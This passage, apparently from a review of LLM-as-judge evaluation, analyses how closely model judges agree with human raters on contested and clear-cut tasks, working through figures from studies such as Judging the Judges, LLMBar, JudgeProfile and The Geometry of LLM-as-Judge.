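In the 70/30 example, even the best model is wrong about a random person's answer 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all items determines the highest possible accuracy. For a model that predicts the whole spread of answers, a perfect prediction gives the lowest possible cross-entropy, which is 0.88 bits here.

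Both limits are hard to estimate from a few raters. If people split 70/30 on every item, three raters will all agree on 37% of items, which will appear to have no unavoidable error. On the remaining items, one rater in three will differ from the majority, so the estimated error averages 21% across all items, well below the true 30%.

Inoshita studied this problem using GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by about 3.4 raters each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, a publicly available classifier disagreed with a random rater 38.8% of the time. An estimate from directly counting the raters' labels put the unavoidable error at 25.8%, which leaves room for improvement. An estimate that corrected for the small number of raters put it at 39.1%, which would mean the classifier was already as good as possible.

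Inoshita splits each comment's raters into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to test the classifier, so that chance quirks in the same labels don't affect both figures. In the 70/30 example, taking the majority answer of three raters and testing it on those same three gives an error of 21%. Testing it on new raters gives 39%, because the three sometimes favour the less common answer. The split prevents the limit from looking too low just because it fits the raters who set it, but it leaves only one or two raters in each group on a typical comment.

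Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimation method, though a share above 100% is impossible. After varying the settings, Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. The data don't support the much stronger claim that the classifier has reached the human limit.

### Experiments on predicting disagreement

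Fifteen teams entered the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition. They predicted the spread of answers on up to four tasks, and most also predicted each rater's answer. The table compares the best result on each task with a constant guess of the most common spread or label in the training data. Lower numbers are better, but the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Spread, best system | Spread, constant guess | Individual answers, best system | Individual answers, constant guess |
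|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrases, from −5 to 5 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Natural language inference | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

On irony, the best system was wrong about an individual rater's answer 29% of the time, hardly better than the 32% for the constant guess. The results were much better on paraphrases and inference, where the same four people labelled the whole dataset and explained their labels in writing. The leading systems used those explanations, which probably revealed much of the answer if they were also supplied with the test items.

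The overall winner gave a language model examples of each rater's earlier answers. The examples helped considerably, while the raters' demographic details made almost no difference. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well the systems would predict new raters' answers.

Ni and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on the raters' labels. The tasks were recognising hate speech, recognising three kinds of emotion, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Some were ordinary chat models, and others were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards answers that a program can check, as in maths.

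For each task, Ni and colleagues used 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones. On each contested item, at least two raters disagreed with the majority, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters. The next table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who chose a given answer on the contested items.

| | Chatbot answers | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
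|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, answering directly | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Chat models, told to reason first | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning models | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| ModernBERT, trained on human labels | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The reasoning models did better than comparable chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons on these items. Chat models improved when prompted to reason first, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model predicted as if everybody would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account.

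A program that always predicted 50% would do better than any of the language-model averages in the table. The true share on every contested item is between a third and two-thirds, so the program could never be off by more than 0.17. This narrow range also makes ModernBERT's error of 0.09 on chatbot answers less impressive. On the random items, its predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.003), so it was probably predicting close to 50% for most pairs.

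The language models did somewhat better at recognising which of the random items would divide people. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across tasks. Noise in the human labels limits these correlations, but it can't fully explain the 0.46 for hate speech, because DeBERTa, another small model trained on human labels, reached 0.55 on the same items.

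Lyu and colleagues used label probabilities instead of percentages. They tested four open models as judges on 14 benchmarks, measuring distance as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence with natural logarithms. On this scale the maximum is 0.83, and the certain model in the 70/30 example is 0.34 from people. Qwen2.5 7B was 0.565 away on average, and several corrections brought it closer:

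| Correction to Qwen2.5 7B | Average distance from people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| Adjusting the temperature | 0.476 |
| Best correction of its output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Adjusting its internal state at one layer | 0.352 |
| Training the model itself on people's ratings | 0.338 |

Adjusting the temperature to make the judge less certain removed less than half of the reducible distance. Lyu and colleagues also tried a 2026 method by Steindl and colleagues that adjusts the judge's output to match the human spread, and its better version reached 0.396. Training on the spread of people's ratings, as in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), worked best but changed about 88 times as many parameters as the one-layer adjustment.

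Some of the improvement probably came from learning how people use the scale. Most summaries in SummEval get a 5 for consistency, and the one-layer adjustment had its largest effect on those ratings, cutting the distance from 0.772 to 0.159. The adjustment must have learned something about individual items too, because it raised the average rank correlation with people's mean scores from 0.449 to 0.579. But it needed human ratings from each task, and early tests showed little transfer between tasks.

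Models tend to be less certain about the items that divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people and several models answered questions about court opinions, with "hard to say" as an option. The less the people agreed on a question, the less certain the models were. Nakamura and colleagues found that, on political texts, models also disagree more with one another when people do. A model's uncertainty can therefore help identify contested items, even if it is a poor estimate of how many people would choose each answer. Ni and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues, tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may estimate those shares better.

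### Objections to predicting the spread

A small panel gives a poor estimate of how a population would answer. On the 70/30 item, a model that predicted the population's split perfectly would still be an average of 0.09 bits from the answers of three raters. The 50/50 model would be 0.13 bits away and the certain model 0.20. With 100 raters, the perfect model's average distance falls to about 0.002 bits.

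When there are few raters, some measures can give the worse model a better score. With one rater per item, the average total variation distance is 0.42 for the perfect model but only 0.30 for the certain model. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its average is lowest for a model that predicts the true shares, however few raters there are. That is a good reason to report it despite its awkward scale.

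Using small panels to choose contested items adds another error. If people overall would split 90/10 on an item, five raters will split 3 to 2 about 8% of the time. Ni and colleagues' selection rule would keep such an item as contested, and a model that correctly predicted 90/10 would seem badly wrong.

Another objection is that the spread of answers reflects carelessness as well as opinion. Suppose everybody would call a comment harmless if they read it properly, but 10% of answers to a yes/no question are random clicks. The labels will split 95/5, and a model will get a better score for predicting disagreement that doesn't exist.

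Requiring two dissenting raters, as Ni and colleagues did, removes some of these cases. Inoshita estimates how often each rater answers at random and corrects for it. Before the correction, irony had more unavoidable error than offensiveness, but afterwards the two were almost equal, at 13.9% and 13.7%. This suggests that much of the original disagreement was noise, although the correction could also treat a rater with consistently unusual opinions as careless.

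Asking annotators to review the labels is more direct. For the competition's inference dataset, the four annotators judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. The competition used the labels from before this review, so its target spreads still contain mistakes that the annotators might have rejected.

Some decisions need a single answer even when people are divided. A website has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and it should not choose at random. As with response sets, it can apply a threshold to the predicted spread, such as sending a comment to a moderator if the model predicts that at least 30% of people would find it toxic. A spread can also produce a better single score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the judge gives them,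 consistently worked better than taking the judge's most likely score.

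## Testing models on tasks where people nearly always agree

When a model disagrees with most people, that is stronger evidence of a mistake on a low-subjectivity task, where people nearly always give the same answer. If 98 out of 100 people say that a review mentions a refund and a model says it doesn't, the model has almost certainly made a mistake. But if people split 70/30 on whether a comment is toxic, a model that gives the less common answer may not be wrong, because many people would defend that answer.

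Agreement is also simpler to measure on clear-cut tasks. The ceiling on agreement is close to 1, so noise in the ratings explains very little of how far a model falls short of it. The choice of reference also matters less, because the majority vote, the average rating and a single careful rater's answers are nearly the same.

The argument has two weak points. People sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and they sometimes agree because they share a rule that nobody gave the model.

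### Marking trivia answers

*Judging the Judges* tested this idea on models from 2023 and 2024. Nine versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs then judged each answer correct or incorrect. The judge models could see the accepted answers, so they didn't need to know any trivia.

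Three people marked 1,200 answers to check that the task was clear-cut. On average, they agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's pi (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.96. The best AI judge, Llama 3 70B, had a pi of 0.88 with people. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo were within about 0.01 of that, and no other judge scored above 0.77.

The 8-point gap is overstated, because each person's own answer counted towards the majority they were compared with. When three people split on a yes/no question, one of them differs from the majority, but two of the three pairs disagree. So if people differ from the majority 1.5% of the time, two people differ from each other about 3% of the time, which is 97% agreement, or a pi of about 0.92.

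Having seen how closely people agreed, the researchers used only one person per answer in the main comparison, so the judges did not have the advantage of a majority reference. The judge's 0.88 should therefore be compared with 0.92, which halves the gap to 4 points.

The best judge agreed with a person on about 95% of answers, and two people agreed with each other on 97%. If every answer has a correct mark and people make mistakes independently, a person is wrong about 1.5% of the time and the best judge about 3%. These are rough estimates, partly because the three people marked answers from only two models, one of which was not among the nine.

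The best judges were good at spotting wrong answers but not vague ones. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%. For example, one question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and an answer that gave the last three as just "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as too vague, though many teachers would accept it. The human markers had instructions to reject such answers, but the standard prompt printed in the paper does not include this rule. But adding the rules to the prompt raised the best judges' agreement only slightly, so the missing rule is at most part of the explanation.

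The researchers also tested the judges with answers that needed no human marking. They gave the judges the word "Sure" as the answer to every question, and Llama 2 70B accepted it many times. Some judges rejected answers copied word for word from the list of accepted answers.

### How 90% agreement can hide a large error

People usually mark a test to get a score, which here is the share of a model's answers that are correct. *Judging the Judges* reports that judges with over 90% agreement with people could still be more than 10 points off the human score. This seems impossible at first, because a judge with 90% agreement disagrees with a person on 40 of a model's 400 answers, which can change the score by at most 10 points, and only if all 40 errors go in the same direction. If 20 are too generous and 20 too harsh, the score doesn't change.

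The likely explanation is that the agreement figure is an average over all nine answering models, while the error is for just one of them. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's average pi of 0.77 corresponds to about 90% agreement, and its scores for eight of the models were within about 4 points of the human scores. But it gave the ninth, Llama 2 13B Chat, 70.5%, while the human marker gave it 56.5%, so it must have disagreed with the human marks on at least 14% of that model's answers.

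The two judges with the highest agreement also made their largest errors on Llama 2 13B Chat. Llama 3 70B scored it 7.5 points too high and Llama 3.1 70B 8.25 points too high, although according to the paper's text, the best judges' errors were at most 5 points. The model's style may have caused these errors. A program that accepted only exact matches gave it 0.25%, so the model probably added extra words to nearly all its answers. The human marking may also have been unusually strict for this model, which is hard to check because only one person marked each answer.

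Most judges were too lenient. To measure this, the researchers assumed that a judge gives the right mark with some probability and otherwise guesses, and they estimated how often it marks an answer "correct" when guessing. By this estimate, Llama 2 70B gave the right mark without guessing 66% of the time, and marked the answer "correct" in 99% of its guesses. It would therefore accept almost every right answer, but also about 34% of the wrong ones (0.34 × 0.99). This leniency helps weak models most, because they give more wrong answers. As a judge, Llama 2 70B raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 5 points and Llama 2 7B Chat's by 11.5.

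### Why a simple text search ranked the models well

One of the two text-matching programs marked an answer correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. Its pi was only 0.64, and it scored every model between 10 and 22 points too low. Yet it ranked the nine models in the same order as the human marks did, except for one swapped neighbouring pair. Over random sets of six models, its rank correlation with the human order averaged 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

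The program mostly erred by rejecting right answers that used different words, and it seldom accepted wrong ones. This lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so the models' ranking hardly changed.

The nine models were also easy to rank, because the scores human judges gave them ranged from 56% to 91.5%. With closer competitors, the program could easily have ranked the wrong model first. It scored GPT-4 Turbo 21.5 points lower than the human judges did, but the runner-up only 15.75 points lower, which cut GPT-4 Turbo's lead from 7.75 points to 2. A text search can therefore separate strong models from weak ones on short factual answers, but it can't reliably choose between two strong ones.

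### Choosing between two answers

Models used as judges often have to choose the better of two answers, and people often disagree about these choices. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a benchmark called LLMBar to test judges on choices that don't depend on taste. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two answers, only one of which follows the instruction. They checked every pair themselves and changed or discarded any in which neither answer was objectively better. Experts agreed on 94% of the choices.

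Zeng and colleagues compare this with 63% agreement on MT-Bench, but that figure includes ties. Without ties, agreement on MT-Bench was 81%, which is still lower than on LLMBar, but by much less.

The researchers adapted 100 of the pairs from existing data on people's preferences. They designed the other 319 to mislead a judge, usually by making the wrong answer look better. For the largest group, they found a similar instruction with a different meaning and used a good response to it as the wrong answer. For example, if the instruction asks for three reasons to learn Spanish, the wrong answer might be a well-written list of tips for learning it. The right answer came from a weaker model and was often less polished.

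The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the right answer with three different prompts.

| Prompt | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which answer is better | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| Adds general rules, such as putting the instruction first | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| Also has GPT-4 write its own criteria and its own answer first | 96.0% | 82.8% |

These percentages measure how often GPT-4 was right, so they should be compared with how often an expert is right, which is higher than how often two experts agree. If two experts agree 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 97% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore close to an expert on ordinary pairs and about 14 points behind on misleading ones. The rules alone raised its accuracy on misleading pairs by almost 8 points, so some of its errors came from not being told what mattered most.

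ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than a coin toss on the misleading pairs. ChatGPT did badly partly because the researchers had removed candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. The scores on misleading pairs therefore show how well judges do on items chosen to be hard, not how often they would be wrong in ordinary use.

### Results from 2026

Newer models agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other on at least one clear-cut task. The task is entity matching, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the film series of that name share a title and a director but are different things. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) each scored 102 pairs of records from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's scores.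 The kappa between their scores was 0.90. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.87 against the average of their scores, GPT-4o had 0.81 and GPT-4o mini had 0.74.

This is not a matched comparison, but the rank correlations give a rough idea of how the model compares with a third person. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.967, so a third person like them would correlate with their average at about 0.975. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.920, which is close to the human level but further below it than the two kappas suggest.

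The raters also agreed on some wrong answers. All the pairs had known answers, and the raters' average was on the right side for all 50 matching pairs but only 43 of the 52 non-matching pairs. A model that got the other nine right would have agreed less with the raters.

The same models did much worse in a larger experiment, in which the researchers showed them a matching program's decision and asked whether it was justified. For records from DBpedia and Wikidata, two general-knowledge databases, the chance that a model scored a right decision above a wrong one was between 0.14 and 0.53; random guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers asked directly whether two records matched, the models separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly for one of the matching programs. But this question was probably much easier, because the researchers had paired most of the non-matching records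 at random.

In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), a model judge rated the quality of computer-written problems about networks. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two experts (weighted kappas of 0.89 and 0.88), but the experts rated only 20 problems.

Other high agreement figures come from measures that are easy to score well on. *SkillSelect-Serve* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a low-cost model to sort more than 35,000 add-on skills for AI agents into four levels of risk. The model's labels were within one level of the reference labels 95.8% of the time. But it labelled only 1.7% of the skills as high-risk. If "high-risk" means the top level, giving every skill the second-lowest level would score slightly higher, at about 98%. The reference labels also seem to have come from a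 stronger model, so the 95.8% is weak evidence of agreement with people.

Small models can do badly even when people agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the correlation between two raters averaged 0.967, yet both model judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the raters' average. These correlations varied widely between types of question (see the table).

| Type of question | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
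|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Maths | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both judges agreed with people most on facts. On maths, where taste hardly matters, Llama 3 8B's scores were almost unrelated to people's. The raters' agreement of 0.967 is for all five types together, so they may have agreed less about writing. Each type had only 60 answers. Both judges are also small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

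For leading models, the entity-matching study is the best evidence here, but it has only 102 pairs, and the two raters were also the researchers. It supports the claim that a leading model can come close to people on a clear-cut task, but not that leading models generally do.

### Sorting items by how much people agree

Researchers can also look for clear-cut items within an ordinary dataset. Elangovan and colleagues did this with MNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which five people labelled each item. They sorted the items by how many people gave the most common label, then compared that label with the one Claude 3 Sonnet gave most often in 20 attempts.

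| MNLI items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and majority | Model matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all the items, the model seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. On the unanimous items, its agreement with people has an alpha of 0.83, well below the 1.00 among the people themselves. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels had made the model's agreement falsely appear human-level. They argue that a model that really approximated the majority would match it when everybody agrees.

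People's alpha on unanimous items has to be 1.00 because the researchers chose the items for unanimity, so it overstates how closely another person would agree with the raters. Suppose that each rater gives the usual answer to each yes/no item 90% of the time. Five raters will all agree on 59% of the items (0.9⁵), almost the same share as in MNLI, but a sixth person would still give a different answer on 10% of those items. A model that matched the five on 89% of them would look 11 points worse than people, although it would be only one point worse than the sixth person.

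A fair comparison therefore needs a person who did not help select the items. One of the paper's charts includes "another human annotator", but the paper does not say that this person was held out, and its tables suggest that they were not. On unanimous items in SummEval, each judge's agreement with this annotator is identical to its agreement with the median rating. This has to happen if the annotator is one of the three who agreed, and would be very unlikely if the annotator had been held out.

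The remedy is to hold out each rater in turn and keep the items on which the other four people agree. For contested items, He and colleagues also held out each rater in turn and sorted the items by the other raters' answers.

The figures published for MNLI are enough to do this calculation. All five people agree on 58% of the items. On another 25%, one person disagrees with the other four, and a fifth of the time that is the held-out person, so the other four agree on a further 5% of items. The other four therefore agree on 63% of items, and the held-out person matches them on 58/63 of those, or 92%. The model matches them on 89% of the 58% and 78% of the 5%, a weighted average of 88%. The same method works for SNLI, a similar dataset.

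| Dataset | Items on which four people agree | Held-out person matches them | Claude 3 Sonnet matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63% | 92% | 88% |
| SNLI | 61% | 91% | 80% |

Elangovan and colleagues were right that the model has a weakness on clear-cut items that the overall score didn't show, but the gaps are smaller than they first appeared. The model trails a person by about 4 points on MNLI instead of 11, and by about 11 on SNLI instead of 20. Selection accounts for the difference, which is more than half of the apparent gap on MNLI and almost half on SNLI.

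### What a failure shows

If a model does clearly worse than a held-out person on a clear-cut task, it isn't applying the raters' shared standard with that prompt. The score doesn't show why, so the next step is to read the disagreements. Elangovan and colleagues print several SNLI items on which five people agreed and Llama 3.1 8B answered differently. Three of these items show how much the causes can vary.

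In one item, the premise is that three women in suits are walking past a building, and the task is to judge whether it follows that three women are travelling on foot. Everybody said it does. The model answered that there was not enough information, which is plainly wrong.

Another example describes two dogs at the edge of the ocean, with boats in the background. All five people said it follows that the dogs are swimming among the boats. The model again answered that there was not enough information, and its answer seems better than theirs.

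In the remaining item, the first sentence describes two women hugging and the second describes men fighting outside a deli. All five people said that the sentences contradict each other, presumably because they assumed that both described the same scene. The model's prompt didn't mention that assumption, and it defined a contradiction as something "logically false" given the first sentence. Two women hugging doesn't rule out a fight between men somewhere else, so the model's answer of "not enough information" fits the prompt.

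Only the first of these is clearly the model's fault. A researcher can correct the reference for the second, add the missing assumption to the prompt for the third, and rerun the test. Any remaining errors are a reason not to use the model for that task, unless they don't affect the result the researcher needs, as with the text search.

### What a pass shows

A model that does as well as a held-out person can probably replace a person on similar items, with the same prompt. Showing that a model does this well takes many items because errors are rare. If people match the reference 97% of the time, an equally good model will make about three errors in 100 items, and one that is wrong twice as often will make about six. Chance can easily produce that difference, so telling the two models apart reliably takes several hundred items. Even a model that makes no errors on 100 items could have a true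 error rate of 3%.

The test also needs enough examples of each answer. Humans marked 91.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's trivia answers "correct", so a judge's overall agreement with them is a poor measure of how well it finds wrong answers. Specific agreement on "incorrect" would measure that.

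## Whether agreement on clear-cut tasks carries over to contested ones

A model that matches people on clear-cut items may still disagree with them on contested ones, because judgements of contested items often depend on how a judge weighs one quality against another. Suppose a judge scores two answers for accuracy and warmth, multiplies each score by a weight, and prefers the answer with the higher total. The table shows two pairs of answers and their totals under two sets of weights.

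| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut pair, answer A | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Clear-cut pair, answer B | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Trade-off pair, answer A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Trade-off pair, answer B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

In the clear-cut pair, answer A is both more accurate and warmer, so judges prefer it however they weight the two qualities. In the trade-off pair, the preference switches from B to A when the weight on accuracy passes 4/7, or about 0.57. A judge with an accuracy weight of 0.6 would therefore agree with a judge at 0.95 on that pair, but not with one at 0.5. All three would agree on every clear-cut pair, so testing them on more of those pairs would not reveal the disagreement.

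Some clear-cut items involve a trade-off, but a lopsided one. If A scored 9 on accuracy and 4 on a second quality, and B scored 3 and 5, only a judge that put less than a seventh of its weight on accuracy would prefer B. Getting such items right rules out extreme weights but little else. In other clear-cut tasks, such as marking TriviaQA answers or picking the answer that follows the instruction in LLMBar, a single quality determines the correct judgement.

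### Judges that agree on the qualities but not on the winner

Real judges may not work like this, so *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 21 models, using 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each model picked the better answer in every pair and, in separate prompts, judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

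The researchers then looked for cases in which two judges had each given a consistent verdict on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% of cases in which they disagreed on at least one attribute. Full agreement on the attributes therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement about the winner.

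The 14.5% probably overstates the effect of weights. The smallest judge, a 0.8-billion-parameter model, disagreed with the others in 35.8% of its cases. It matched the datasets' own labels 48% of the time, no better than chance, so many of its choices were probably noise. Without the two smallest judges, the 14.5% falls to about 12%. It falls to 7.5% if two judges must share at least 40 attributes, although that also changes which pairs of answers qualify. The judges also recorded only which answer had more of an attribute, not how much more. Two judges could agree that A is more accurate and B is warmer, use the same weights, and still prefer different answers because one thinks the difference in warmth is larger.

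The weights are better evidence. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights by predicting its choices from its attribute verdicts. The weights of two different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Random errors would not produce these differences, because each judge's weights came out nearly the same in two halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99.

Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than how much each attribute matters. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more detailed 92.5% of the time, but on which had the right final answer only 66% of the time. Their agreement across all 87 attributes was 85.9%, which is high partly because many of the attributes are easy to recognise.

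People showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test. Seven raters judged 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time and on the winner 57.6% of the time. The researchers hand-picked the pairs and two or three attributes for each, so the result shows that people can agree on the attributes and still disagree on the winner, but not how often this happens.

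### The same judges and raters on three questions

Differences between models do not show whether a model's priorities match people's. For that, the same people and models have to answer both a checkable question and a subjective one about the same items. A team at Microsoft, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, made this comparison with 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every answer on three rubrics:

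- task quality, which is whether the answer meets the requirements of the question, from 0 to 2;
- linguistic acceptability, which is whether it reads as natural and grammatical to a native speaker, from 0 to 2;
- hallucinations, which is whether it contains unsupported content, yes or no.

Mukherjee and colleagues treat task quality as checkable and the other two as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between two individuals of each kind.

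| Rubric | Two people | A model and a person | Two models | Model-human as a share of human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

These models were nearly as good as a person on task quality but not on the other two rubrics, so a researcher who tested only task quality would have overestimated them.

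Noise in the ratings explains little of the drop. If we treat the correlation between two people as the reliability of one rater, a perfect predictor would correlate with a single person at 0.69 on task quality and about 0.60 on the other rubrics. This ceiling is 13% lower on the other rubrics, while the models' correlation with people is 43% to 50% lower. Dividing the models' correlations by the ceiling gives 0.61 on task quality, 0.35 on linguistic acceptability and 0.40 on hallucinations.

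It is less certain that subjectivity caused the drop. People's ratings of task quality correlated at only 0.474, so even the checkable rubric was far from clear-cut. There is often a fact of the matter about whether an answer contains unsupported content, and a model could differ from raters because the raters did not look it up. Judging natural phrasing requires knowing the language well, so a low score there may come from weak Odia or Kannada rather than different taste. The study still shows that a model's agreement with people on one question is a poor guide to its agreement on another, even for the same items.

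Some of the published examples do look like differences in priorities. A woman who had given birth by Caesarean asked, in Malayalam, about having a normal delivery next time. The models' standard favoured a thorough account of the dangers, such as rupture of the uterus. People preferred an answer that first acknowledged what she wanted and said that many such births go well, then discussed the risks in proportion. An answer can be excellent by one of these standards and mediocre by the other. (The researchers picked the examples by hand and present them only as illustrations.)

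### What the angles measure

Mukherjee and colleagues report most of their results as angles. They list one rater's scores on all the items, subtract that rater's average, and treat the resulting list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per item. The cosine of the angle between two raters' arrows is exactly the Pearson correlation between their scores:

θ = arccos |r|

A correlation of 1 is an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0.5 is 60°, and no correlation is 90°. For a single rubric, the angle therefore contains nothing that the correlation does not. (It contains slightly less, because the absolute value gives a model that always contradicts people an angle of 0° as well.)

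For the angles, the researchers measured the models and each held-out rater against the same standard, the average of the other two raters.

| Rubric | Average model | Held-out person | Gap | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 4.3° | 51.2° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 11.0° | 67.6° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 9.3° | 65.5° |

Without matching, the models would have looked better than people on task quality, because they correlated at 0.519 with the average of all three people, while two people correlated at 0.474 with each other. The best of the five models, at 55.3°, did slightly better than a person on task quality, but on each of the other rubrics the best model was still at 67° or more.

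### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

On linguistic acceptability, two models agreed with each other as closely as two people did (0.356 and 0.357), yet a model and a person agreed much less (0.207). This can happen because raters of each kind share a standard of their own. Suppose that each person's score is the people's shared score plus an individual deviation, and each model's score is the models' shared score plus a deviation. If all the deviations are independent, then

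model-human correlation = c × √(model-model correlation × human-human correlation)

where c is the correlation between the two shared scores. The agreement among models depends only on how large their individual deviations are, and has nothing to do with c. On linguistic acceptability, two models would correlate at 0.356 if their shared standard were identical to people's, if it were unrelated, or if it were the exact opposite.

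Solving the formula for c, which requires the human ratings, gives 0.83 on task quality, 0.58 on linguistic acceptability and 0.67 on hallucinations. The models' shared standard was therefore fairly close to people's on task quality but much further from it on the other two.

Averaging the scores of several models reduces noise by cancelling their individual deviations, but it doesn't remove a bias in the standard they share. On task quality, the average of two models matched the human reference better than a held-out person did. On the other rubrics, the average of all five matched it less well than one person did. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would also fall short, though by less than a degree on hallucinations.

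The study was limited to three raters per item, five models (some now old), and a single checkable rubric, and it had only 60 items in Odia. Its results also varied greatly between languages. The models' agreement with one another exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. On a separate set of medical answers in three languages, 14 models' ratings barely correlated with people's (0.093 on average). But that dataset merges its raters into one pool, so we can't tell how much of the low correlation is due to the human raters.

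### Emotional support from 49 models

Skill on objective tests may also fail to carry over to how a model behaves. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models, released over 24 months, on giving emotional support in short conversations. GPT-5.5 played the person in distress, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including advice restraint, which means not rushing to solve a problem when somebody wants to be heard.

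Advice restraint was the leading models' weakest quality, averaging 8.28, while safety averaged 9.60. Advice restraint usually held steady or improved from one generation of a model to the next, but it fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so a single overall score would have hidden the change. GPT-5.4 later recovered 1.71 points. Among Qwen models, generation predicted support quality better than parameter count did, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.57.

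When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to advise only if asked, its score rose by 3.46 points, to 9.32. Two judges from other companies measured a smaller but still clear rise of about 1.6 points. This fits the account in terms of weights, since GPT-5 could still both listen and solve problems but by default put more weight on solving them.

The study is stronger evidence of uneven progress than of a complete failure to carry over, because most new generations did not get worse. It compares model generations and sizes, which are an indirect measure of skill on objective benchmarks. It also measures how models behave in a conversation, whereas a model judge has to recognise good behaviour in conversations it took no part in.

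A bigger difficulty is that no humans scored these conversations on the same rubric. Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are a poor standard here, because two people's ratings of such conversations correlate at only about 0.45. They rely instead on three checks: judges from different companies agree with one another, the main result also appears with other judges, and older judges rank the models in much the same order. All three measure agreement among models, and the Microsoft results show that this can be high when agreement with people is low.

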